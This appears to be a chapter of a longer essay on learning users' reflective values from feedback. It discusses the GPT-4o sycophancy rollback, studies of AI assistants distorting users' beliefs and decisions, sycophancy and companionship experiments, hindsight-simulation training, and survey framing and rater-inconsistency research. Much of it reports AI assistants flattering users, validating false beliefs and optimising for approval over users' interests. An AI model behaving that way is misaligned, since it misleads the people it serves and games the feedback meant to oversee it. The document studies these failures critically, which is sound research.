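The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, is evidence that approving ratings can mislead, even though rating is a deliberate act and so might seem to come from system 2. OpenAI published one account of the episode on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

In the longer account, OpenAI describes an update that combined several candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change was the new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had some reason to trust the signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is more ambiguous, since people may give one because a reply is right or because it agrees with them. Memory, which carries information about a user between conversations, made the sycophancy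 worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions gave good results, as did the A/B tests. No deployment test measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The in-house testers who had doubts were experienced model designers who talk to each new model at length to catch problems the tests miss, but none of them had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI later said it made the wrong call when it chose to rely on the test results despite these doubts.

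The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

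In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the earlier of its two accounts, OpenAI blames short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later one, it puts more of the blame on the mix of rewards, the missing tests and the decision to overrule the testers, and it commits to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. I find the later remedy more convincing because long-term satisfaction is still something that users report, and someone who spent April hearing that her anger was justified might well have been satisfied in June. OpenAI also doesn't explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

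It is also uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account compares versions trained with and without those ratings.

### What users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which an AI assistant might leave people worse at judging or deciding for themselves. The researchers, from Anthropic and several academic groups, took 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They had AI models do the reading, to protect users' privacy. A small model removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential harm:

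- *Reality distortion*: the user may come away with false beliefs, for example because the assistant confirms that her colleagues are spying on her.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user hands over a moral judgement, for example by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over an action that ought to express her own values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

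More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Large errors were therefore rare, but this figure doesn't rule out smaller ones.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. These figures describe what could happen, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

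Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline for all rated conversations. Where the harm seemed to have happened, the share was below the baseline if users had acted on a distorted value judgement or on something the assistant had drafted, but above it if they had adopted false beliefs.

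The December conversations may help explain these ratings. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write, then came back to say they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me". Others became convinced of elaborate conspiracies, and some ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most of this second group expressed continued belief rather than regret.

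Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers detected these cases. They often identified a distorted action by the regret the user expressed, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. They identified a false belief by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is a compliment. So we can't tell from the ratings how often people regret sending drafted messages. The researchers might not have counted a user who was glad she sent one, and they would have missed a user who regretted it but never returned to the chat.

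Other reasons for caution are that people who click thumbs up or down may differ from those who don't, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to someone. If a user endorses that wish, a company has little justification for overruling it on Frankfurt's account.

Even so, whatever the exact figures, asking users later can reveal the harm in one kind of case and miss it in the other. Suppose the assistant drafts an angry letter to the café owner's landlord and she sends it. A week later the landlord has withdrawn his offer, and if the operator asks her then, she'll say the letter was a mistake. Now suppose the assistant instead persuades her that her brother criticises the plan only out of envy, and she stops listening to him. When the café runs out of money, she blames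 the location and remembers the assistant as the one who believed in her. She would give the same warm answer whether the operator asked after a week or a year.

A delayed judgement corrects an error that events reveal to the person judging, but not an error in the beliefs or standards she judges by. The stability test in the working definition of a reflective value has the same limit, because a false belief can be very stable.

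It doesn't follow that training on preferences must produce an assistant that misleads people. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 360 prompts designed to invite trouble and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Then they let the preference model pick its favourite from larger and larger batches. If it had favoured the harmful replies, their share among the winners would have grown with the size of the batch. The share hardly moved in either direction. So the scores didn't reproduce the bias in users' thumbs, but they gave no protection against such replies either. (The model that graded the replies was noisy, which may have hidden a small effect.)

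### Experiments on flattery and companionship

Usage records can't separate the effect of a reply from the kind of person who receives it. To do that, researchers have to assign replies at random. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments that did so with 2,405 participants in the United States.

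They first measured how common the behaviour is. Eleven leading models endorsed what users had done, or proposed to do, 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of someone who had left their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that you should take your rubbish home if there are no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

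In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In another, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Afterwards, all participants rated how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or put things right.

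| Experiment | Feeling in the right, after sycophantic replies | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, human-like or machine-like style | up 62% | down 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as from a person or an AI | up 43% | down 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | up 25% | down 10% |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Neither a warm style nor the belief that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, but participants who saw the adviser as objective were affected more.

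The order of events is worrying for an operator that collects ratings, because participants rated the reply after it had already changed their opinion of their own conduct. If the reply told a participant she was right and convinced her, she would then see it as accurate.

The experiments are limited evidence about lasting values. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, not whether they apologised. In the live chats, participants told only their own side of the story, so some may have had good reason to think they were in the right. We also don't know how participants would have rated the same replies a month later, after talking to the other person.

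In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer. They were interested in a distinction from research on addiction between *liking* an experience, which is how pleasant it is, and *wanting* it, which is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but in gambling or substance abuse a person can keep seeking something that no longer gives them much pleasure.

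The researchers used a *steering vector* to vary how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its user. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and some directions in those lists correspond to traits of the output. They trained one such direction to produce relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and gradual self-disclosure. They then multiplied it by a number, λ, and added the result to the model's internal numbers. A positive λ strengthens the behaviour and a negative λ weakens it, so they could set its level like a dose in a drug trial.

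More than 3,500 participants used randomly assigned versions, some of them for a month of repeated conversations. The relationship-seeking versions were more appealing at the start, but this advantage shrank over the weeks, while signs of attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship grew. Moderately relationship-seeking versions appealed most. A month of use brought no detectable improvement in psychological or social health.

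An operator who measured return visits, or satisfaction in the first week, would have judged the relationship-seeking version a success. Only repeated questions about enjoyment would have shown the decline. The wording of the later question also matters. "Would you like to keep your companion?" measures wanting, which grew in this trial even as enjoyment fell. These results are averages, though, and mild attachment over four weeks is far from addiction.

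### Simulating hindsight

A developer that wanted to train on delayed judgements where users can recognise their mistakes would have to wait months for some outcomes. By then it would probably have replaced the model that gave the advice. Many users would also never report back.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a shortcut in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their diagnosis is that a person who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. An assistant can therefore raise its score by making people optimistic. They change what the evaluator knows at the time of the rating:

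1. The assistant advises a user, for instance a shopper who wants a television with a particular feature.
2. The user decides what to do, given the advice.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. The television arrives, say, and turns out to lack the feature.
4. An evaluator sees this outcome and then rates the original advice.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these ratings, with the same algorithms that it would use for ordinary RLHF.

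Liang, Hu and colleagues compared training on immediate ratings with training on hindsight ratings in three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Language models stood in for the users during training. Assistants trained on immediate ratings learned to please users but served them badly, while those trained on hindsight ratings helped users more with their actual goals. When human participants tried the shopping assistants, those with the hindsight-trained version met their goals more often and were more satisfied.

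The researchers argue that simulated outcomes can help even if they come from the AI's own picture of the world, because an assistant no longer gains by raising false hopes that the next step of the simulation will expose. That seems right for an assistant that hides what it knows, but it is less reassuring about one that doesn't know. A television's features are on record, so the simulation can expose the omission. The café owner's local tax, however, may be missing from the simulator's knowledge as well as from her figures. Then the simulated café is still open after four months, the evaluator approves of the encouraging reply, and training reinforces the reply that will cost her the savings. If one model both gives the advice and simulates its results, more simulations won't help, because they will all have the same gap.

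One advantage of simulation over asking real users later is that the evaluator doesn't have to be the person the assistant persuaded. Someone who was never told that the brother was envious can look at the failed café and see that ignoring him was a mistake. But a stranger can't endorse anything on the café owner's behalf. She might have preferred a failed café to a year of her brother's advice, and a simulation of her would reflect that preference only if someone had included it.

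### How knowing the outcome distorts the verdict

Judgements made in real hindsight can be distorted too, by *hindsight bias*. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975) describes experiments in which people read about a historical event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who had been told which outcome supposedly occurred rated it as more likely than the other participants did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Similarly, a café owner who has run out of money may think that anyone could have predicted it, and blame the assistant for not warning her, even though it was far from obvious beforehand.

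People also judge the quality of a decision by its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions to participants, such as whether to operate on a patient, and gave them the odds that the doctor knew. Participants rated the same decision, made on the same information, more highly when the patient survived.

Training on delayed ratings could bias an assistant towards caution. Suppose it correctly tells a hundred users that their plans have a 70% chance of working. If they all go ahead, about thirty plans will fail, and many of those users will mark the advice down. If the assistant had talked all hundred out of trying, about seventy would have missed a success, but hardly any of them would find out. An operator can average out luck by comparing two versions of the assistant on similar users, since each version gets its share of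 failures. But this doesn't remove the bias, because users can't mark advice down for successes they don't know they missed.

Self-justification can push a verdict the other way. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose one of two to keep, and then rate the appliances again. The second time, they rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that some of this would happen even if nobody's preferences changed. A first rating is imprecise, and the choice gives more information about what the person liked all along, so her second rating will tend to agree with the choice. In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman pooled experiments designed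 to remove this artefact and still found an effect.

A five-year lease is a much bigger commitment than an appliance. If the café owner signed hers after the assistant encouraged her, admitting that the advice was bad means admitting that she shouldn't have signed, so she may prefer to think well of both the advice and her decision.

An operator can't correct for these biases by subtracting a fixed amount from every late rating, because a failed café can make one owner too harsh and another too forgiving. It can reduce them by asking about facts instead of merit. "When did you first learn about the local tax?" gives an owner less to excuse or regret than "Was the assistant's advice good?", and the operator can check her answer against the transcript.

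## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Asking the café owner when she learned about the tax helps because that is a different question from whether the advice was good. Psychologists and survey researchers have often changed their results by 20 percentage points or more with a small change of wording. Only some of these experiments are evidence that people don't know what they want, because researchers use the word "framing" for three different things.

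### Same options, different emphasis, different question

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known case in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that a disease was about to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

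Saving 200 of the 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400 of them, so someone who cares only about how many people live should choose the same programme in either version, however cautious or bold they are. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen differently had they read the other description. Those students would be inconsistent in the strict sense, because each would give two different answers about identical options.

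Other experiments keep the topic the same but stress different reasons. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. The share in favour was 85% when the question began with the importance of free speech and 45% when it began with the risk of violence. People can care about both, and no particular weighting of the two is logically required. Mentioning violence also suggests that it is likely. So a person who would answer the two versions differently hasn't contradicted herself, though she probably hasn't settled how to balance speech against safety.

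Sometimes rewording a question changes what it means. Kenneth Rasinski's *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (1989) compares two versions of a question from a large American survey. In the mid-1980s, at most a quarter of respondents said the country spent too little on "welfare", but more than 60% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". "Welfare" meant particular programmes, and people can dislike those programmes and still want to help the poor.

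The two questions from the start, about telling you plainly that your plan is a mistake and supporting your decisions without question, are the same kind as Rasinski's. A user may say yes to both because she wants objections while she is planning and support once she has decided. Or she may have been thinking of her savings when she answered one and her haircut when she answered the other. The words "mistake" and "support" also bring different reasons to mind, as in the rally experiment. Her two answers conflict when applied to the café, but neither question asked her about it.

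To find out whether a user is inconsistent, the operator would have to keep the assistant's behaviour the same and change only the description. For example, it could ask some users whether the assistant should mention a mistake it finds in their figures, and others whether it should keep quiet about one, since nobody can coherently want both.

Even then, the equivalence may be open to dispute. David Mandel argued in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make that programme better than one under which 400 die. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. But in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016), Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin found that the effect survived such clarifications. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued more generally, in *Information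 Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), that speakers don't choose between equivalent descriptions at random, so listeners can reasonably draw conclusions from the choice. A user who reads "Should the assistant hold back from criticising you?" may infer that the company has had complaints about criticism.

### Five effects from survey research

In 1940, pollsters asked some Americans whether the country should *allow* public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should *forbid* them. Of those with an opinion, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them (Donald Rugg, *Experiments in Wording Questions: II*, 1941). *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz, 1986) traced much of the gap to people without strong views, who say no to either question because both allowing and forbidding sound like taking action. An operator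 would therefore find more opposition if it asked whether the assistant should be allowed to comment on users' relationships than if it asked whether to forbid such comments. Most of the difference would come from users who don't mind much either way.

People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), gave one group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 60% agreed. They gave another group the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and 57% agreed. The two figures add up to 117%, so if the groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements. When a third group had to choose between the two statements, 46% blamed individuals.

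Agreement bias may explain some of the cases where users said yes to both candour and support, since both questions were worded in a way that encouraged agreement. The usual remedy is to make people choose between the two, but a user who wants objections during planning and support afterwards has a coherent view that a forced choice would not let her express.

An earlier question can supply a standard for answering the next one. In a 1948 experiment described in *The Current Status of American Public Opinion* (Hyman and Sheatsley, 1950), 36% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether Russia should do the same for American reporters. People who had claimed this right for American reporters found it hard to deny it to communist ones. We can't say which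 order gives the true answer, because the second group was thinking about fairness and the first group mostly wasn't. Similarly, users who have just said that an accountant should report every error will probably ask for more candour from an AI assistant.

Surveys that leave out a "don't know" option collect opinions from people who have none. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop, Robert Oldendick and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion. Most of these opinions disappeared when the interviewer first asked whether people had a view. Questions about an assistant's tone are less extreme because they concern something real, but many users have never thought about how an assistant should treat their plans. A form with only "yes" and "no" still records an answer from them.

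In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their status as organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. The last result suggests that the default of not donating kept many people from a choice they would have made if simply asked. But people may also treat a default as advice. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein found that people took the default as a sign of what the policy-maker thought they should do. A user who leaves the assistant on "friendly" because she presumes the company knows best has a reason for her choice, but the company can't learn from it what she herself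 prefers.

### Why small changes have large effects

One explanation is that many of these answers express constructed preferences, which people form when they are asked. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews the evidence, much of it on preference reversals, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein had demonstrated in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. People focus more on the amounts of money when they name a price, and more on the odds when they choose. If they were recalling a preference they already had, the method of asking shouldn't change which bet they favored.

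John Zaller developed a similar account of political opinions in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). On most issues, people hold conflicting considerations. They answer a question from the few that come to mind, and the wording affects which ones do.

Suppose 60% of the café owner's considerations about criticism favour candour and 40% favour support. If a question brings three of them to mind at random and she goes with the majority, she will favour candour with a probability of about 65%. Mentioning her savings or her brother's laughter changes this probability, even though her considerations stay the same. If the question mentions her savings, one of the three is certain to favour candour and only one of the other two has to agree, so the probability rises to 84%. If it mentions her brother's laughter, one of the three is certain to favour support and both of the others have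 to favour candour, so the probability falls to 36%.

On this account, as on Armstrong's, someone could learn roughly what the mixture is by asking her in enough ways. But her answer to any one wording mostly reflects what the question brought to mind. People with no relevant considerations will also answer, out of politeness or to get the task over with, but rewording the question will not uncover a view because they don't have one.

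### Unstable answers in training data

In the paper that pointed out the ambiguity of "helpful", Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should make this distinction before they train on people's ratings. They sort answers into four categories:

| Category | Where the answer comes from | Typical sign | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | Wildly different ratings of something nobody would have a view about | Leave it out or give it less weight |
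| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | The rating changes with the wording, and there is more than one sensible way to judge the item | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The rater was confused or careless, or the task was faulty | A high rating for an obvious failure | Repair the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | The same answer at different times and in different wordings | Train on it |

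A single answer is not enough to tell which category it belongs to, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. A developer can give a rater the same item again later, reword it, swap the order of two replies, or check whether the rater takes a similar position on several items about the same value. On a 100-point scale, they count two ratings as consistent if they are no more than 15 points apart. They estimate that repeating some items would add 5–10% to the cost of collecting ratings, and that adding reworded items would raise the total increase to 15–25%. The tests would not catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", because her ratings would be consistent.

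Most datasets of this kind can't be tested once they've been collected, because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used two that partly allow such testing. In PRISM, people from many countries talked with various AI models and rated the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person rated the same reply from the same model to the same prompt on different occasions, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person greeted a model with "Hello" on three occasions and gave the same friendly greeting and offer of help 10, 50 and 100 points. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether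 the musician Kanye West is a good role model. They called this a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

The difference in the greeting's ratings is not a wording effect, since the words were identical each time. It may not reflect a non-attitude either. PRISM participants usually opened a conversation by rating replies from several models to the same message, so this person may have given the greeting 10 points beside a better one and 100 beside worse ones. The researchers assigned the categories themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They report that all 18 inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges were non-attitudes, but that follows almost directly from their definition. Because they looked only at inconsistent cases, the 44 don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

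PluriHarms tests wording more directly, although it varies the wording of the requests being rated, not the question put to the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests that the same people had rated, and judged three to be equivalent. On those three, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and 0 to another version of the same request.

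A single researcher judged which requests were equivalent, and the three pairs are less closely matched than "equivalent" would mean. In the first pair, one request involved ignoring a reactor's alarms and the other involved suppressing its automatic shutdown. Raters scored the first 15 points higher on average, which could be an effect of the wording or a judgement about a real difference. The second pair asked how to look for weaknesses in an app. For this pair, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only one point because the differences in each direction cancelled out. In the third pair, one question was about the degrees that senior executives at Goldman Sachs usually hold, and the other was about its chief executive's education. They are equally harmless, but they are different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a supplementary survey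 with items adapted from the same two datasets, including the pair about the app, but only 15 people took part, and two of them (about 13%) gave inconsistent ratings.

The most practically important result is that filtering out inconsistent raters can change which requests a developer classifies as harmful. More consistent raters scored requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average, so inconsistency didn't simply average out. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, which classified a request as harmful if most of the raters scored it above 50. They report that filtering changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. In their detailed results, they list 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half of raters took part and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but they don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. If the percentage combines both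 counts, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

It is also unclear whether the filtered verdicts are better. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured a rater's inconsistency as the spread of her scores within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to the spread of all her scores. But requests within a theme differ in how dangerous they are, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones could look less consistent than one who gives everything in the theme 95 points. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a trained model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer can't solve the problem by recruiting people with particular traits.

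The instructions that raters receive can change the data as well. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a simple driving game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. Everyone learned the same scoring rules and then compared pairs of short routes. Only the question differed between groups:

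- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people to compare routes in a driving task, and worded the question differently for different groups. A detour that collects a coin may have the better immediate outcome, while heading straight for the destination is the better decision. Asking about immediate outcomes made people's choices follow the points scored along the route more closely, a small but statistically significant effect. Asking about decision-making had a smaller effect, which could have been chance. Reward models trained on answers to either of these targeted questions led to near-perfect driving more often than models trained on answers to a question without a specific target.

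In a second version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. The researchers meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people count the value of where the vehicle ended up. It had no significant effect of that kind, but instead shifted their answers significantly towards judging the quality of the driver's decisions.

Each group had only nine or ten people, and judging routes on a grid is much simpler than judging advice. The choices also don't show that anyone was inconsistent, because the three questions have different correct answers. But a reward model is trained only on which option won, not on which question raters were asked. If raters compared the café owner's two possible replies, they would probably choose the encouraging one when asked "Which reply would please the user more?" and the one that mentions the tax when asked "Which reply shows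 better judgement?" An operator could choose the wording to get a preferred result, or could skew the result unintentionally by not thinking about the instruction.

### General questions and concrete ones

Companies often ask about broad qualities, such as whether users want the assistant to be factual or creative. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM data to test how well such answers match the way people rate actual replies. Before talking to any model, 1,396 participants rated the importance of various qualities in a model's replies. Each then rated replies in a few conversations, which gave 29,347 ratings for the analysis. The data are from late 2023, and the models' replies were short by current standards, with a median of 57 words.

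Chen and colleagues tested whether people's stated priorities guide their ratings, for example whether people who say they care about facts give higher scores to replies with more facts. They measured seven qualities from the text, for instance by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content. On average, people's priorities had no detectable effect on how much they rewarded these features. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, they found that people who gave a quality higher priority gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, though the effect was only about one point on a 100-point scale.

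So the participants' general answers did contain information about how replies come across, which simple measures of text capture badly. The 21 models' reputations for different qualities were closely correlated, but the match between priorities and ratings remained after the researchers adjusted for the general impression of quality.

Chen and colleagues found that reply length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, influenced ratings more than anything else they measured. A typical increase in length was associated with a rating about 5.6 points higher. People also judged longer replies to be more factual, so a user who asks for facts may reward length without knowing it. Participants sometimes mentioned length in their written comments. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later replies. The relative importance they gave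 their general priorities didn't predict this.

This suggests that an operator should ask about things the assistant does. If the question is "Is honesty important to you?", the café owner has to decide what honesty involves, and almost nobody will say no. She can accept or reject a specific reply if the operator asks, "If you ask for help with a name and the assistant notices a missing tax, should it mention the tax first?" The evidence for concrete questions is indirect, because Chen and colleagues studied requests that people volunteered after reading replies, not answers to a concrete question. The software that searched for these requests also found only about a fifth of them.

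Two other studies compare people's descriptions of their preferences with their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 professionals saw pairs of invented emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The emails differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Across 750 comparisons, people mostly wanted help with replies that took effort, and urgency made no difference on average. But when they ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

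Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices with simple scoring rules. Weights based on the rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, slightly fewer than equal weights for all four factors (58.9%). Weights based on the choices themselves predicted 61.3%.

The gap is small, and part of it may come from how the researchers built the rules. Urgency and effort were almost tied in the rankings, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, but the rule based on those rankings gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%. The weights based on choices may also have had an unfair advantage, since Lai and colleagues don't describe testing them on a separate set of choices. The "behaviour" in this study was also only answers to questions about imaginary emails. A fairer conclusion is that answers about specific cases predicted other such answers better than a general ranking did, which fits what Chen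 and colleagues found.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI model that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices themselves. The model correctly predicted 74% of the new choices when it had seen the person's earlier choices, 71% when it had read their instructions, and 65% when it had no information about them.

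Much of the shortfall came from how people wrote their instructions. When an AI model wrote the instructions from their earlier choices, predictions reached 73%. The AI model's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. Written instructions worked better than choices for 28% of participants, but people were poor judges of which method suited them. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two models to act for them, 56% of those for whom the choice mattered picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than guessing.

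### Why a good prediction can still be the wrong guide

These comparisons show which evidence better predicts what someone will choose, but not which better tracks her reflective values, because they judge the evidence by how well it matches her choices. If the same habit or mistake affects her earlier and later choices, a record of the earlier ones will predict the later ones well, including the mistake. A description of what she wants will look inaccurate whenever she doesn't act on it.

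Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment contains a possible example. Some participants showed a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais, which standard theories of rational choice rule out. They might prefer a guaranteed prize to a gamble on a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when the chances of winning either fell by the same proportion. Choice data had a greater advantage over written instructions when people showed such patterns more often.

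When Allais put a problem of this sort to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1952, Savage made the forbidden pair of choices. He wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that after thinking it over he had reversed one of them and concluded that he had corrected an error. A model trained on his first answers would have predicted more choices like them, and a test like Ellis and Huang's would have scored those predictions as correct if Savage had made his later choices without stopping to think. But when Slovic and Tversky gave people the arguments on both sides in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), most of those who had made Allais's choices kept to them. So we can't assume that the pattern is a mistake, and we can learn whether a person regards it as one only from how she reacts to the arguments.

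The café owner's usage records may predict perfectly that she will accept ten more names late at night, while the note in her settings that she wants to stop after a few predicts badly. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when what they say differs from what they choose, for example because they give too much weight to the present. But the note isn't necessarily what she wants on reflection either, since she may have written it without much thought. Lai and colleagues' participants might have been wrong about themselves when they put urgency first, or they might have been describing when they think they ought to use an AI. To find out, someone would have to show them the pattern in their choices and ask whether they wanted an assistant to follow it.

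## How effort and attachment change the answer

Survey researchers use "engaged" for respondents who think about the questions, but product teams use it for people who open the app every day. A company that wants thoughtful answers can easily end up with answers from heavy users instead. The café owner may talk to her assistant for hours every day and still click through its survey in twenty seconds, while someone who uses the assistant twice a month may spend ten minutes on the same form.

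Answering effort, the thought a person gives to a question, affects how well her answer represents what she thinks. Attachment, meaning how heavily she uses the product and how much she feels she depends on it, can change what she thinks, and it also affects whether the company hears from her.

### Settling for an acceptable answer

The psychologist Jon Krosnick set out the standard account of low effort in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991). To answer well, a person has to interpret the question, search her memory for relevant information, combine it into a judgement, and pick the option that fits. Many people do less, which Krosnick called *satisficing*, a term he took from Herbert Simon for settling on an acceptable option instead of looking for the best one.

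In its weak form, the person goes through all four steps carelessly. She picks the first option that seems reasonable, or agrees with whatever statement she is shown. In its strong form, she skips the memory search and the judgement. She may then say that things should stay as they are, give every item the same rating, or answer "don't know".

People are more likely to satisfice when a question is harder and when they have less ability or motivation to answer it. How an assistant should balance encouragement against accuracy is a hard question, and someone who is asked it by a pop-up in the middle of work has little motivation to think it through.

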